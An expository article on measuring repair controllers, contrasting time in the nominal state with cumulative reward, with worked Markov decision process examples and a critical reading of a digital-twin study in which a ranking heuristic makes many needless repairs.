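# Time in the Nominal State versus Cumulative Reward as Measures of a Controller

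## How a repair controller works and how it is scored

A repair controller is a program or a fixed rule that monitors a system for faults and decides at regular intervals which repair, if any, to apply. Such controllers restart servers, recalibrate sensors and schedule maintenance. A natural measure of a controller is the share of time the system spends in working order.

Suppose two controllers maintain identical machines, each of which breaks down in one period out of three. The first controller repairs its machine only when it has broken, while the second repairs before every period, broken or not. An inspector who checks at the end of each period finds each machine working two times in three, but the second controller spends three times as much on repairs. Najafi and Mirzaei (2026) reported a similar result in *Optimal Sequential Decision-Making for Error Propagation Mitigation in Digital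 Twins*. In their digital twin (a virtual model that takes in data from its physical counterpart), one controller kept the system healthy about 81% of the time but scored little better than no repairs at all.

### The machine as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of ending in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a) that gives the expected immediate reward for that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

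The machine above comes from a teaching problem, Georgia Tech's *Machine Repair Example*. It is either in the nominal state, where it works as intended and needs no repair, or in the failed state. At the start of each period, the controller either continues or applies a repair action, meaning any available corrective step, whether or not it is needed. A machine that starts a period in the nominal state fails during that period with probability 1/3. A failed machine stays failed until the controller repairs it. Repair always works, but the machine can fail again during the same period, also with probability 1/3.

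A repair costs 1, whatever state the machine was in. Running a failed machine costs 2 per period, and running a nominal one costs nothing. As rewards, these are −1, −2 and 0. The sign is a convention. Control engineers minimise costs, while researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) maximise rewards. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) treat minimising costs and maximising rewards as the same problem with the sign flipped, and "controller" and "policy" as synonyms.

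A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. To find the best one, take each state in turn, add the immediate reward of each action to the value of the states it may lead to, and keep the action with the highest total. In symbols, the value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states and γ is a discount factor, on which more below. For the machine the comparison is short. In the nominal state, continuing and repairing lead to exactly the same future, a 2/3 chance of nominal and a 1/3 chance of failed, so continuing wins by the price of the repair. In the failed state a repair costs 1 and buys that same future, while continuing costs 2 and leaves the machine failed. The best policy therefore continues when the machine is nominal and repairs when it has failed. A list like this, with the best action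 for each true state, can serve as a reference policy: a yardstick against which an evaluator checks what some other controller did.

### When the controller has only labels

The first of the two controllers knows the true state, which few real controllers do. In Georgia Tech's full problem, the controller doesn't know the state and instead gets an inspection result at the end of each period. The result is either GOOD or BAD, and it is wrong with probability 1/4. The controller also never learns the cost of running the machine while failed, since a cost of 2 would reveal the failure.

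This is a partially observable Markov decision process. It has the same four ingredients, plus a set of possible observations and an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation in each true state. (In the general version, these probabilities may also depend on the last action.) The controller keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible true state given what it has observed, and its policy assigns actions to beliefs instead of states. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, a correctly computed belief contains all the information in the past record about the current state, so the controller can discard the record.

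Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ after action a and observation o:

b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s),

where the sum runs over the old states and ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, splits the calculation into a prediction step, which accounts for how the system may have changed, and a correction step, which brings in the observation.

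Just after a repair, the controller is certain that the machine is nominal. One period later, the prediction step gives probability 2/3 that the machine is still nominal and 1/3 that it has failed. Suppose the inspection then returns BAD, a label that a nominal machine gets with probability 1/4 and a failed one with probability 3/4. The correction step multiplies each predicted probability by the matching label probability, which gives 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 for nominal and 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 for failed. Dividing each by their sum, 5/12, gives a belief of 2/5 for nominal and 3/5 for failed. If the label had been GOOD, the same steps would have given 6/7 for nominal.

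The same label can lead to different beliefs, depending on what came before it. If the controller ignores the BAD label, runs the machine for another period and then receives GOOD, its belief in the nominal state is 12/23, or about 52%, compared with 86% when GOOD comes straight after a repair. A rule based only on the latest label would treat both situations the same.

After a first BAD label, the controller's belief that the machine has failed is 3/5. Continuing then has an expected cost of 3/5 × 2 = 1.2 in the coming period, while repair costs 1. After a first GOOD label, continuing has an expected cost of only 2/7. In line with these costs, Georgia Tech's solution for a run of three periods is to repair after BAD and continue after GOOD. Although this is the best available policy, two in five of its repairs after a first BAD label will be made on a working machine. Such repairs, made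 while the system is in the nominal state, are called false interventions.

How many unnecessary repairs a controller should accept depends on the costs. Kreidl works through a similar machine in which a repair costs 5 and a period of faulty operation costs 10. In the last period, with no later costs to consider, the best controller repairs whenever its belief in a fault exceeds the ratio of the repair cost to the cost of faulty operation, here 0.5. If faulty operation costs 50 instead, the threshold falls to 0.1, so the best controller sometimes repairs a machine that is very probably fine.

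With two states, a belief is a single number. Designers of large controllers, however, have to approximate beliefs and optimal policies, because computing them exactly is "wildly intractable" in general (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*).

### Adding up rewards over time

A controller acts many times, and its rewards have to become one score. The discounted return does this by counting later rewards for less:

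r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps the total finite when the task has no end, and it also favours reward that comes soon. Kaelbling and colleagues give it a concrete reading. The discounted return equals the reward a controller would expect to collect if, after every step, the run had a probability of 1 − γ of stopping.

If the discount factor γ is interpreted as the probability that a run continues after each step, a run lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. This average is called the effective horizon. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses the same approach, except that the run restarts instead of stopping.

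That paper shows that the long-run average reward of the restarting process is exactly (1 − γ) times the discounted return of the original process.

Najafi and Mirzaei set γ to 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 2 seconds at their step length of 0.02 seconds. A reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so the horizon is not a cut-off. But in a 20-second simulation, the first six seconds carry about 95% of the total weight.

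Discounted return depends on the starting state and gives more weight to early steps. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) consider this a defect in tasks that never end, in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*. Average reward, the reward per step over the long run, weights all times equally and, under mild conditions, is the same from any starting state. Discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ tends to average reward as γ approaches 1, a classical result that *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) restates.

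Consider the two controllers from the opening, with γ at 0.99. If the machine starts in the nominal state, the discounted return is −33 for the controller that repairs only failed machines and −100 for the one that repairs every period. If the machine starts in the failed state, the first return becomes −34 and the second is still −100. The average rewards are −1/3 and −1 per period from either start. The average form has a practical use in maintenance planning, where *Leaf It to Renewal* (2025) defines the best maintenance policy as the one with the lowest long-run cost per unit of time.

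### Four measures and the data they need

Four measures of a controller run through everything that follows.

| Measure | Definition | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| State occupancy | The fraction of time the system spends in a given state, here the nominal one | True state |
| Cumulative reward | The rewards of a run combined into one score, as discounted return or average reward | True state, action taken, reward table |
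| Action-mismatch rate | The fraction of time the applied action differs from the reference policy's action for the true state | True state, action taken, reference policy |
| Detection delay | The time from the onset of a fault to the first application of the right repair | True state, action taken, the reference policy's repair for each fault |

Every row requires the true state, which the controller does not have. In simulation the state is available because the simulator generates it. In the field an evaluator has to recover it some other way, such as by taking the machine apart afterwards. The controller's own labels are a poor substitute. The machines in the opening are nominal at 67% of inspections, but labels with a 1/4 error rate would read GOOD at only 58% of them.

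People supply both the reward table and the reference policy, and the two are often not independent. Najafi and Mirzaei use their reward table to compute their reference policy, which is the optimal policy when the controller knows the true state. Anyone who disputes the rewards may then have grounds to dispute the mismatch rate as well.

Georgia Tech's machine is small enough to work out all four measures by hand, for the two controllers of the opening and for a third that repairs after every BAD label and continues after every GOOD one. Let w be the share of inspections at which the third controller's machine is nominal. This controller runs a failed machine only when the label is GOOD, which happens in (1 − w)/4 of periods. So w = 2/3 × (1 − (1 − w)/4), which gives w = 3/5. Its mismatches are false interventions in 15% of periods (3/5 × 1/4) and missed interventions in another 10% (2/5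 × 1/4). In a missed intervention, a fault is present and the controller does not apply the repair it needs. The controller repairs in 45% of periods at a cost of 1 and runs a failed machine in 10% at a cost of 2, for an average cost of 0.65.

| Controller | Nominal at inspection | Average reward per period | Action-mismatch rate | Mean detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs only a failed machine (knows the true state) | 67% | −0.33 | 0% | 0 periods |
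| Repairs every period | 67% | −1.00 | 67% | 0 periods |
| Repairs after a BAD label | 60% | −0.65 | 25% | 1/3 period |

Delay here is the number of periods a failed machine keeps running before its repair. The controller that repairs every period scores better on occupancy and delay than the one that follows the labels, but worse on average reward and mismatch rate.

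## The digital-twin study that reported the split

Najafi and Mirzaei published their study in April 2026. Their simulated system is larger than Georgia Tech's machine, with four states instead of two and five repairs instead of one. They ran seven controllers on it, ranging from one that always knows the true state to one that never repairs anything.

### A machine and its twin, both simulated

According to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a digital twin takes in data from its physical counterpart, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information therefore has to flow both ways. For example, data from an aircraft engine's flights might update the model, and the model's predictions might then determine when the engine goes in for maintenance.

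Najafi and Mirzaei's digital twin is a set of simple models paired with a more detailed physics simulator instead of a physical machine. It comes from their companion paper, *Hidden Markov Inference Framework for Error Propagation Mitigation in Modular Digital Twins* (2026), where they call it a "toy example".

The machine has six modules. An actuator smooths the incoming command and drives a mass on a damped spring. Two sensors measure the position of the mass, each with its own lag, offset and noise. A fusion module averages the two readings, with 60% of the weight on sensor A, and a final module computes a performance score from position and velocity. For each module, the twin has a linear formula that predicts the output from recent inputs and outputs. The residual is the difference between the twin's prediction and the simulator's output, and different faults produce different patterns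 in the residuals.

The system is always in one of four states. In the nominal state, it needs no repair. In the noisy-sensor state, the readings of one or both sensors become more erratic. In the changed-dynamics state, the mass no longer responds as the twin predicts, perhaps because of friction or a new load. In the drift state, a sensor reading slowly accumulates an offset.

### How the controllers get their labels

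Najafi and Mirzaei used a hidden Markov model to recover the state from the residuals. This is like the partially observable process described earlier, but without actions or rewards. The system moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities, and each state produces residuals with its own average and spread. The companion study tested the method on a 20-second run with faults injected on a schedule. The run was nominal for the first 5 seconds, then had extra sensor noise for 5, a weakened position response for 4.5 and a growing offset on sensor A for the last 5.5. The model does not label the states it fits, so the researchers matched each one to the scheduled condition it overlapped most. The method identified the states well, but had some trouble telling the noisy-sensor state from the nominal one.

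In the controller study's ten simulated data sets, the labels were right about 99.5% of the time in the nominal state, 99.6% in drift and 80% under changed dynamics, but only 21% in the noisy-sensor state, where about 79% of observations were labelled nominal. Drift and changed dynamics shift the average of the residuals, whereas extra noise mostly widens their spread, which is harder to detect.

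A live controller would probably face worse labelling errors than these. The labelling algorithm finds the most likely sequence of states for a whole run, so a label can depend on residuals from later in the run, which a live controller wouldn't yet have. The simulation also draws each new label independently, so a noisy sensor has only about a 9% chance of being labelled nominal ten times in a row, and the fault soon shows up in the labels. If the errors came in long blocks, as they easily can when an algorithm labels whole stretches of time, a controller might miss the fault entirely.

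Using four states is a simplification. Najafi and Mirzaei compared models with two to nine states, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The eight-state model scored best, with the seven-state model close behind.

### Faults, repairs and rewards

The controller study takes its transition probabilities from the same fitted models. At each step of 0.02 seconds, a nominal system stays nominal with probability 0.997 and moves to each of the three faults with probability 0.001. The first fault therefore occurs after 333 steps on average, or 6.7 seconds. Faults seldom clear on their own. A noisy sensor returns to nominal with probability 0.003 per step, while drift and changed dynamics mostly turn into each other.

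At each step the controller either does nothing or applies one of five repairs. It can reduce the weight of sensor A in the fused reading, reduce the weight of sensor B, smooth the sensor signals more heavily, re-estimate the twin's model of the moving mass (the "plant"), or subtract an estimated offset from a sensor. Each repair has a certain probability per step of fixing its target fault and has no effect in any other state, including the nominal one.

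| Action | Target fault and chance of success per step | Reward if nominal | Reward if noisy sensor | Reward if changed dynamics | Reward if drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | none | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Reduce weight of sensor A | Noisy sensor, 0.60 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Reduce weight of sensor B | Noisy sensor, 0.60 | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Smooth the signals more | Noisy sensor, 0.40 | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
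| Re-estimate the plant model | Changed dynamics, 0.70 | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.9 | −0.2 |
| Subtract the offset | Drift, 0.80 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

The reference policy follows directly from the table: do nothing when nominal, and otherwise apply the repair with the highest reward for that fault.

In this study, the reward for a repair depends heavily on whether the system needed it, whereas in Georgia Tech's machine a repair costs the same in either state. Reducing the weight of sensor A earns +0.7 per step when a sensor is noisy and −0.1 when nothing is wrong. A faulty system under the right repair therefore earns far more reward than a healthy system under a needless one, even though the healthy system scores better on state occupancy.

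### The seven controllers

The optimal controller sees the true state and follows the reference policy, while the next five have only the labels. One of these, a belief-based planner, chooses the action with the best expected long-run reward given its current belief. It approximates the optimal policy by finding good actions for about 200 sample beliefs and generalising from those.

Two more controllers learn by trial and error in the simulator. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards, with one entry for each action at each of 286 possible beliefs, and updates it over 5,000 practice runs. REINFORCE adjusts the probability of each action directly over 10,000 runs. Both receive the same Bayesian beliefs as the planner.

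A simpler controller, a waiting rule, repairs only after it receives the same fault label several times in a row. Najafi and Mirzaei tried one, two, three and five repeats and chose two repeats, which gave the highest return on a separate set of runs. The seventh controller never intervenes.

The remaining controller, the ranking heuristic, had the split result. It uses TOPSIS, a general method for ranking options on several criteria at once.

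1. It updates a running estimate of the state, made up of 70% of the old estimate and 30% of the newest label.
2. It scores each of the five repairs on five criteria. These are the expected gain in the performance score (weight 0.35), the expected gain in the affected module (0.25), the expected reduction in drift (0.15), stability (0.10) and cost (0.15).
3. It puts the criteria on a common scale, applies the weights, and constructs two imaginary repairs. One has the best value found on every criterion and the other has the worst.
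4. It measures each real repair's distance from both and calculates d₋/(d₊ + d₋), where d₊ is the distance from the best and d₋ the distance from the worst. The repair with the highest result wins.
5. If the estimated probability of the nominal state is above 0.75 and a proxy for the performance error is below 0.25, it discards the winner and does nothing.
6. To prevent rapid switching, it holds an action for at least 0.5 seconds, or 25 steps.

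The ranking compares repairs only with one another, so one always ranks first, even when none is worth applying. Step 5 is the only step of the heuristic that can result in doing nothing. The heuristic also uses neither the reward table nor any prediction of what will happen next.

The heuristic is a demonstration rather than an established industrial controller. Najafi and Mirzaei introduced it in the companion study, with coefficients they chose by hand for a hypothetical example. They warned that some criteria overlap, so certain signals may count twice, and that the rule for doing nothing lacks fixed error limits. That version also ranked repairs partly by the size of the residuals, and it ran alongside a separate correction that subtracted estimated errors from the twin's outputs. The controller study drops the separate correction, so all seven controllers choose from the same list of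 actions, and it computes the criteria from the running average of labels. A poor result for this version is weak evidence against ranking methods in general.

### The results

Najafi and Mirzaei simulated 1,000 runs of 20 seconds for each controller. The last two columns below place each controller on a scale from no intervention (0%) to optimal (100%), calculated from their averages.

| Controller | Mean discounted return | Fraction of time nominal | Position on the scale, by return | Position on the scale, by occupancy |
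|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 99.4 | 0.995 | 100% | 100% |
| Belief-based planner | 93.9 | 0.940 | 83% | 88% |
| Q-learning | 90.5 | 0.921 | 73% | 84% |
| REINFORCE | 89.7 | 0.916 | 70% | 83% |
| Waiting rule | 81.6 | 0.872 | 46% | 74% |
| Ranking heuristic | 72.9 | 0.812 | 19% | 61% |
| No intervention | 66.6 | 0.525 | 0% | 0% |

By occupancy, the ranking heuristic achieves 61% of the possible improvement over doing nothing. By return, it achieves 19%.

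Najafi and Mirzaei describe this as a collapse in reward, meaning that the heuristic's return ends up close to the return for doing nothing, though it is still well above zero. They also call the heuristic "actively harmful" when the labels are poor, which goes further than their averages support, because the heuristic beats inaction by 6.3 points of return and 29 percentage points of occupancy.

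Occupancy and return rank all seven controllers in the same order, but they give different assessments of how good the ranking heuristic is. This difference matters most to an operator who has only that controller and wants to know whether it is good enough.

The return for doing nothing is as high as 66.6, compared with 100 for a run with no faults and no repairs, because the runs start in the nominal state and the return gives most weight to the first few seconds. With the published fault rates, a controller that does nothing earns about 77 points on average before the first fault. After that, it loses about 10 points, while the optimal controller gains about 22 by continuing to collect rewards for healthy running and correct repairs.

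### Why the system stays healthy while the score falls

Najafi and Mirzaei start their explanation with the rule that a repair affects only its target fault. When the ranking heuristic repairs a nominal system, the transition probabilities don't change, so the expected time in the nominal state is the same as if the controller had done nothing. However, the reward for that step is between −0.1 and −0.5 instead of +1.0. They conclude that a designer who tracked only the time in the nominal state might think the heuristic was performing adequately.

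This follows from the model's definitions and doesn't depend on any simulation result. It is less clear why the heuristic makes so many needless repairs. According to Najafi and Mirzaei, poor labels often cause it to mistake the nominal state for a fault, but when the state is nominal, the label is wrong only about 0.5% of the time. Labels are much less reliable when a sensor is noisy. The sensor is then often labeled nominal, which would lead to missed repairs instead.

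The heuristic's rules can multiply the effect of a small error rate. Suppose the system has been healthy for a while, so the estimated probability of the nominal state is close to 1. A single false label lowers the estimate to 0.7, below the threshold of 0.75, and the heuristic starts a repair. The next correct label raises the estimate to 0.79, but the 25-step hold has already begun. If a label arrives at every step and 0.5% of labels are false, needless repairs would take up about 11% of healthy time.

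That is still too little. A controller that behaves well until the first fault and is then wrong almost all the time would come close to both the reported return and the 63.7% of time that the heuristic reportedly spends on the wrong action. It would be wrong for about 68% of an average run. Its return would be the 77 points from before the first fault, minus 2 to 11 points for needless repairs afterwards, or 66 to 75. This is only an inference from the averages. If it is right, something in the heuristic keeps a repair going long after the fault has cleared. The second condition in step 5 might do that, and so might the timing of the labels, because the heuristic updates its estimate at "transition events" in the simulator and not on a fixed clock.

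Another of Najafi and Mirzaei's experiments suggests that the rule matters more than the labels. They raised the accuracy of noisy-sensor labels from 20% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, with 300 runs per controller at each level. The ranking heuristic improved but stayed below the belief-based planner at every level, even when the only labels with a substantial error rate were those for changed dynamics.

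Najafi and Mirzaei attribute the planner's success to caution, meaning that it usually does nothing when it is unclear whether a sensor is noisy. If the nominal and noisy-sensor states are equally likely, the reward table gives doing nothing an expected immediate reward of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, slightly less than the 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.30 for reducing the weight of sensor A. Doing nothing has the higher expected immediate reward only when the probability of the nominal state is above 0.52.

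They argue that concern for future rewards tips the planner towards inaction at a slightly lower probability than that. In their model it should do the opposite, because a repair can't make a nominal system worse and has a 60% chance per step of fixing a noisy sensor. At an even split, future rewards therefore favour repair. The planner's inaction may be due more to its approximate method, or to beliefs that are usually well above 0.52, than to concern for future rewards.

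### Occupancy figures that don't agree

Najafi and Mirzaei report a second set of occupancy figures, from a test in which they varied the discount factor. These figures differ from those in the main comparison.

| Controller | Nominal in the main comparison | Nominal in the discount-factor test |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 99.5% | about 99.5% |
| Belief-based planner | 94.0% | 96–97% |
| Ranking heuristic | 81.2% | 93–94% |
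| No intervention | 52.5% | about 62% |

The discount factor can't be the cause for the last two controllers, because neither uses it, and the occupancy figures barely changed as it varied. Chance is also an implausible cause of the heuristic's gap. The test used 300 runs per setting, against 1,000 in the main comparison, but a gap of 12 to 13 percentage points would be at least six standard errors even if individual runs varied as much as mathematically possible.

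The published transition probabilities imply that a system with no intervention is nominal 52.6% of the time in the long run. The average is higher over a run that starts in the nominal state, about 60% over 20 seconds and 63% over 15, because faults take time to appear. The 52.5% figure therefore looks like a long-run value, although Najafi and Mirzaei present it as the result of 20-second runs. The 62% figure looks like an average over whole runs. No similar calculation is available for the ranking heuristic, whose time in the nominal state depends on details of its behaviour.

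At 81% occupancy, the ranking heuristic is 13 points behind the belief-based planner, a clear difference. The gap is only about 3 points if the heuristic's occupancy is 93–94%, so a monitor that tracked occupancy alone would show two nearly equal controllers. The higher figure would make the case against relying on occupancy much stronger, but it comes from the smaller experiment.

The reported spread of returns is also hard to reconcile with the model. For no intervention, Najafi and Mirzaei give a standard deviation of 5.2 around the mean of 66.6. With the published fault rates, half of all runs have no fault in the first 4.6 seconds, and those runs score at least 80 whatever happens next. A standard deviation of 5.2 is too small for that many high scores. The mean is more consistent with the model, since the transition probabilities and the reward table imply a return of about 68.

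Najafi and Mirzaei have published their simulation code on GitHub. Rerunning it would be the most direct way to find out which occupancy figure is right for the ranking heuristic and why the heuristic keeps repairing. Until someone does, 81% is best treated as the reported figure for the main experiment, and the conflicting figure of 93–94% as unexplained.

### What the simulation leaves out

The faults and their frequency are all artificial. The transition probabilities come from models fitted to simulated runs with injected faults, so they describe the testbed, not an actual machine. They also stay constant, while real equipment and sensors degrade over time.

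Najafi and Mirzaei set the repair probabilities by engineering judgment, without maintenance records. To see how much this mattered, they scaled all the probabilities down together, in ten steps, to a tenth of their original values. Every controller did worse, but their order stayed the same, with the ranking heuristic still close to no intervention. This test doesn't show what would happen if only one repair were much less effective than they assumed. The rewards are also a matter of judgment, but the order mostly stayed the same in similar tests with altered rewards.

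Repairs in the simulation take effect immediately. In practice, re-estimating a model or recalibrating a sensor takes time, and the system may move to a different state before the work finishes.

The split depends most on the assumption that a needless repair never disturbs a healthy system. Najafi and Mirzaei acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since recalibrating a working sensor can make it worse. They expect that modeling such side effects would widen the gap in return between the ranking heuristic and the planner. It would also lower the heuristic's occupancy, because some of its needless repairs would push the system out of the nominal state. How much needless repairs lower occupancy therefore depends on how often they disturb the system, and in this simulation they never do.

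## Why time in the nominal state cannot show needless repairs

In Najafi and Mirzaei's simulation, a needless repair reduces the reward but never disturbs a healthy system. Whenever this is true, needless repairs do not directly affect time in the nominal state, no matter how many the controller makes or how much each one reduces the reward. This follows from the definition of occupancy.

### Occupancy with and without actions

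Let d(s) be the long-run occupancy of state s. State-action occupancy, d(s, a), is the fraction of time that the system spends in s while the controller applies action a. Adding up d(s, a) over the actions gives d(s):

d(s) = Σ d(s, a), where the sum runs over all actions a.

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "state occupancy" for this sum, but *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) sometimes uses the term for d(s, a).

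Georgia Tech's machine is a small example. The controller that repairs after every BAD label and continues after every GOOD one divides its time as follows.

| State | Continues | Repairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 45% | 15% | 60% |
| Failed | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The "Continues" and "Repairs" columns hold the state-action occupancies, and the totals are the state occupancies. This controller's average reward is the sum of each state-action occupancy multiplied by its reward, −(0.15 × 1) − (0.10 × 2) − (0.30 × 1) = −0.65. An evaluator who has only the totals can't calculate this, because the 60% could also be all continuing, with no needless repairs.

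The same calculation works for any Markov decision process:

average reward = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), where the sum runs over all states and actions.

The reward at each step depends on the state and the action taken, so the reward for taking action a in state s counts in proportion to d(s, a), the share of time spent on that pair. Zahavy and colleagues prove this for average reward. They also prove it for discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ, provided that later steps are discounted at the same rate in d(s, a).

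As *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains, a planner can also recover the policy, the rule for choosing actions, from state-action occupancy. Dividing d(s, a) by d(s) gives the share of visits to s on which the controller chooses a. In the table, the controller repairs on 15%/60% = 1/4 of its visits to the nominal state, which matches the inspection's error rate.

Some planning methods therefore treat the values of d(s, a) as unknowns and solve for those that give the highest average reward, subject to the condition that the system enters each state as often as it leaves. *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (2014) credits this approach to Manne in 1960. A planner that used only d(s) could not include the penalty for a needless repair.

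### Why the actions drop out

Let π(a|s) be the share of visits to state s on which the controller chooses action a. The condition that the system enters each state as often as it leaves is then

d(s′) = Σ d(s) π(a|s) T(s, a, s′), where the sum runs over all states s and actions a.

Suppose that every action in the nominal state, N, has the same transition probabilities, so that T(N, a, s′) can be written T(N, s′). The shares π(a|N) add up to 1, so the terms for the nominal state add up to d(N) T(N, s′), and the equations no longer depend on the choice of action in that state.

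If the controller behaves as before in every other state, the equations for d(s) therefore do not change. They have a single solution as long as the system can get from any state to any other, so d(s) stays the same.

The average reward can still change. The worst case is a switch from always taking the best-paid action in the nominal state to always taking the worst-paid one, which lowers the average reward by

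d(N) × [highest R(N, a) − lowest R(N, a)].

No other change confined to the nominal state can reduce the reward by more. In the digital twin, rewards in the nominal state range from +1.0 to −0.5, so the largest possible reduction at 81% occupancy is about 1.2 per step.

The argument also holds for individual runs. If two simulations use the same random numbers and the same actions in every fault state, but different actions in the nominal state, both systems fail and recover at the same steps. Their state records are therefore identical, and so is anything an evaluator could calculate from them, such as the number of faults or the longest healthy stretch. Sampling more often or running the simulations longer would not reveal the difference in actions.

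*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the general form of this result, that policies which take equivalent actions in every state visit the states in the same way. The premise used for the digital twin also appears in *Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (Hammar and Stadler, 2024), where it applies to restoring computers that may or may not be compromised.

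The condition about other states matters because a controller with a memory can violate it. The digital twin's ranking heuristic holds each action for at least half a second. If a fault begins partway through a needless repair, the right repair may have to wait for the rest of the hold, which is a quarter of a second on average if the fault comes at a random moment. Needless repairs can then lower occupancy indirectly, but the time lost is time with an unrepaired fault, and the needless repair itself still does not directly reduce occupancy.

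### A two-state example

Consider a system that is either nominal or faulty. At each step, a nominal system develops a fault with probability 0.01, whatever the controller does. A faulty system returns to nominal with probability 0.5 per step with a repair and 0.01 without one. The rewards are +1 for leaving a nominal system alone, −0.5 for repairing it, +0.5 for repairing a faulty system and −1 for leaving it alone.

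Over the long run, faults begin as often as they end. If h is the fraction of time in the nominal state and r is the probability per step that a fault ends, then 0.01 × h = r × (1 − h), which gives

h = r / (r + 0.01).

A controller that repairs every fault has r = 0.5 and so h = 0.5/0.51, or 98.0%, while one that ignores faults has r = 0.01 and h = 50%. The formula doesn't depend on what the controller does in the nominal state, so the four fixed rules form two pairs, and the rules in each pair have the same occupancy.

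| Controller | Time in the nominal state | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs only faults (ideal) | 98.0% | +0.99 |
| Always repairs | 98.0% | −0.48 |
| Never repairs | 50.0% | 0.00 |
| Repairs only when nothing is wrong | 50.0% | −0.75 |

The gap between the first two controllers is 1.47. This equals the limit from the proof, which is 98.0% of the time multiplied by the difference of 1.5 between the two rewards in the nominal state.

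Occupancy and reward also rank the controllers differently here. The controller that always repairs keeps the system nominal for 48 percentage points more of the time than the one that never repairs, yet its average reward is lower. The two measures ranked Najafi and Mirzaei's controllers alike because of the particular controllers and rewards involved, so an evaluator can't count on the same agreement elsewhere.

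Most faulty controllers would fall between the first two rows. If a controller repairs every fault and also repairs needlessly on a share q of nominal steps, its average reward is 0.99 − 1.47q, but its occupancy is 98.0% for every value of q. If q exceeds about two thirds, the operator would do better to switch the controller off, but could not tell this from its occupancy.

### When a needless repair can cause a fault

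Real repairs can damage a working system, and then the fraction of time in the nominal state does fall. Suppose a repair in the nominal state raises the probability of a fault from 0.01 to 0.06. For the controller that always repairs, the fraction becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.06), or 89.3%. The ideal controller stays at 98.0% because it never repairs a nominal system.

Time in the nominal state now reflects only a small part of the harm. The controller that always repairs averages −0.39, which is 1.38 below the ideal. If it had spent the same 89.3% of its time in the nominal state but taken the best action at every step, it would have averaged +0.95. The extra time in the faulty state therefore accounts for only about 0.04 of the shortfall, or 3%. The rest comes from needless repairs while the system was nominal.

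The average reward rises from −0.48 to −0.39 even though the controller is now breaking the system, while occupancy falls, as it should. A repair earns +0.5 on a faulty system and −0.5 on a nominal one, so a controller that repairs at every step earns more when there are more faults to repair. Najafi and Mirzaei expect disruptive repairs to reduce the ranking heuristic's reward further. They may well be right, since the heuristic often applies the wrong repair, but disruptive repairs don't reduce every controller's reward under such a reward table.

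The cause of a fall in occupancy can also be hard to identify. A controller that never touches a nominal system, but applies the repair on only 15% of faulty steps, also keeps the system nominal 89.3% of the time, with an average reward of +0.81. An operator who sees only the 89.3% can't tell which of the two controllers is running, or whether it should repair more or less.

Lower rates of needless repair are harder to notice. Suppose the controller repairs every fault and also makes a repair at one nominal step in ten, and each needless repair still adds 0.05 to the probability of a fault. Occupancy then falls from 98.0% to 97.1%. The occupancy of a single 1,000-step run has a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points, so one run would not reliably reveal the difference. The average reward, however, falls from 0.99 to 0.84.

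### When occupancy is informative

Time in the nominal state gives that state's full contribution to the reward if all the actions available there earn the same, because a bad choice then loses no reward. This is true of a controller that only chooses between two free diagnostic checks while the system is healthy. It is rarely true when the controller can also choose a repair, because few repairs are free.

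The record of states is also enough when the actions can be inferred from it. This is possible if the controller has only one available action in the nominal state, or if it follows a known rule and always sees the true state. Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Predicting the Evolution of Controlled Systems Modeled by Finite Markov Processes*, consider a road surface with eight levels of damage. The policy calls for resurfacing at the first five levels and replacement at the last three. They show that a road that starts in the first five never reaches the last three, so they can conclude that the policy will never replace it without a separate record of what the road crews did. This inference fails when a controller acts on unreliable labels, because it can take different actions in the same true state.

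The remaining possibility is that the action shows up in what the system does next. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert, have studied this because their recordings often show the expert's states without the actions. In *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of an expert who moves around a circle clockwise and an imitator who moves counterclockwise. Both spend the same time at each point, but a record of transitions, or which state follows which, would distinguish them.

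*Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about how much such a record leaves out. When the expert and the imitator control the same kind of system, the difference between their state-action occupancies has two parts: the difference between their transitions, and the difference between the actions they use to make the same transitions. If each transition could have come from only one action, the second part is zero and an evaluator needs only the transitions.

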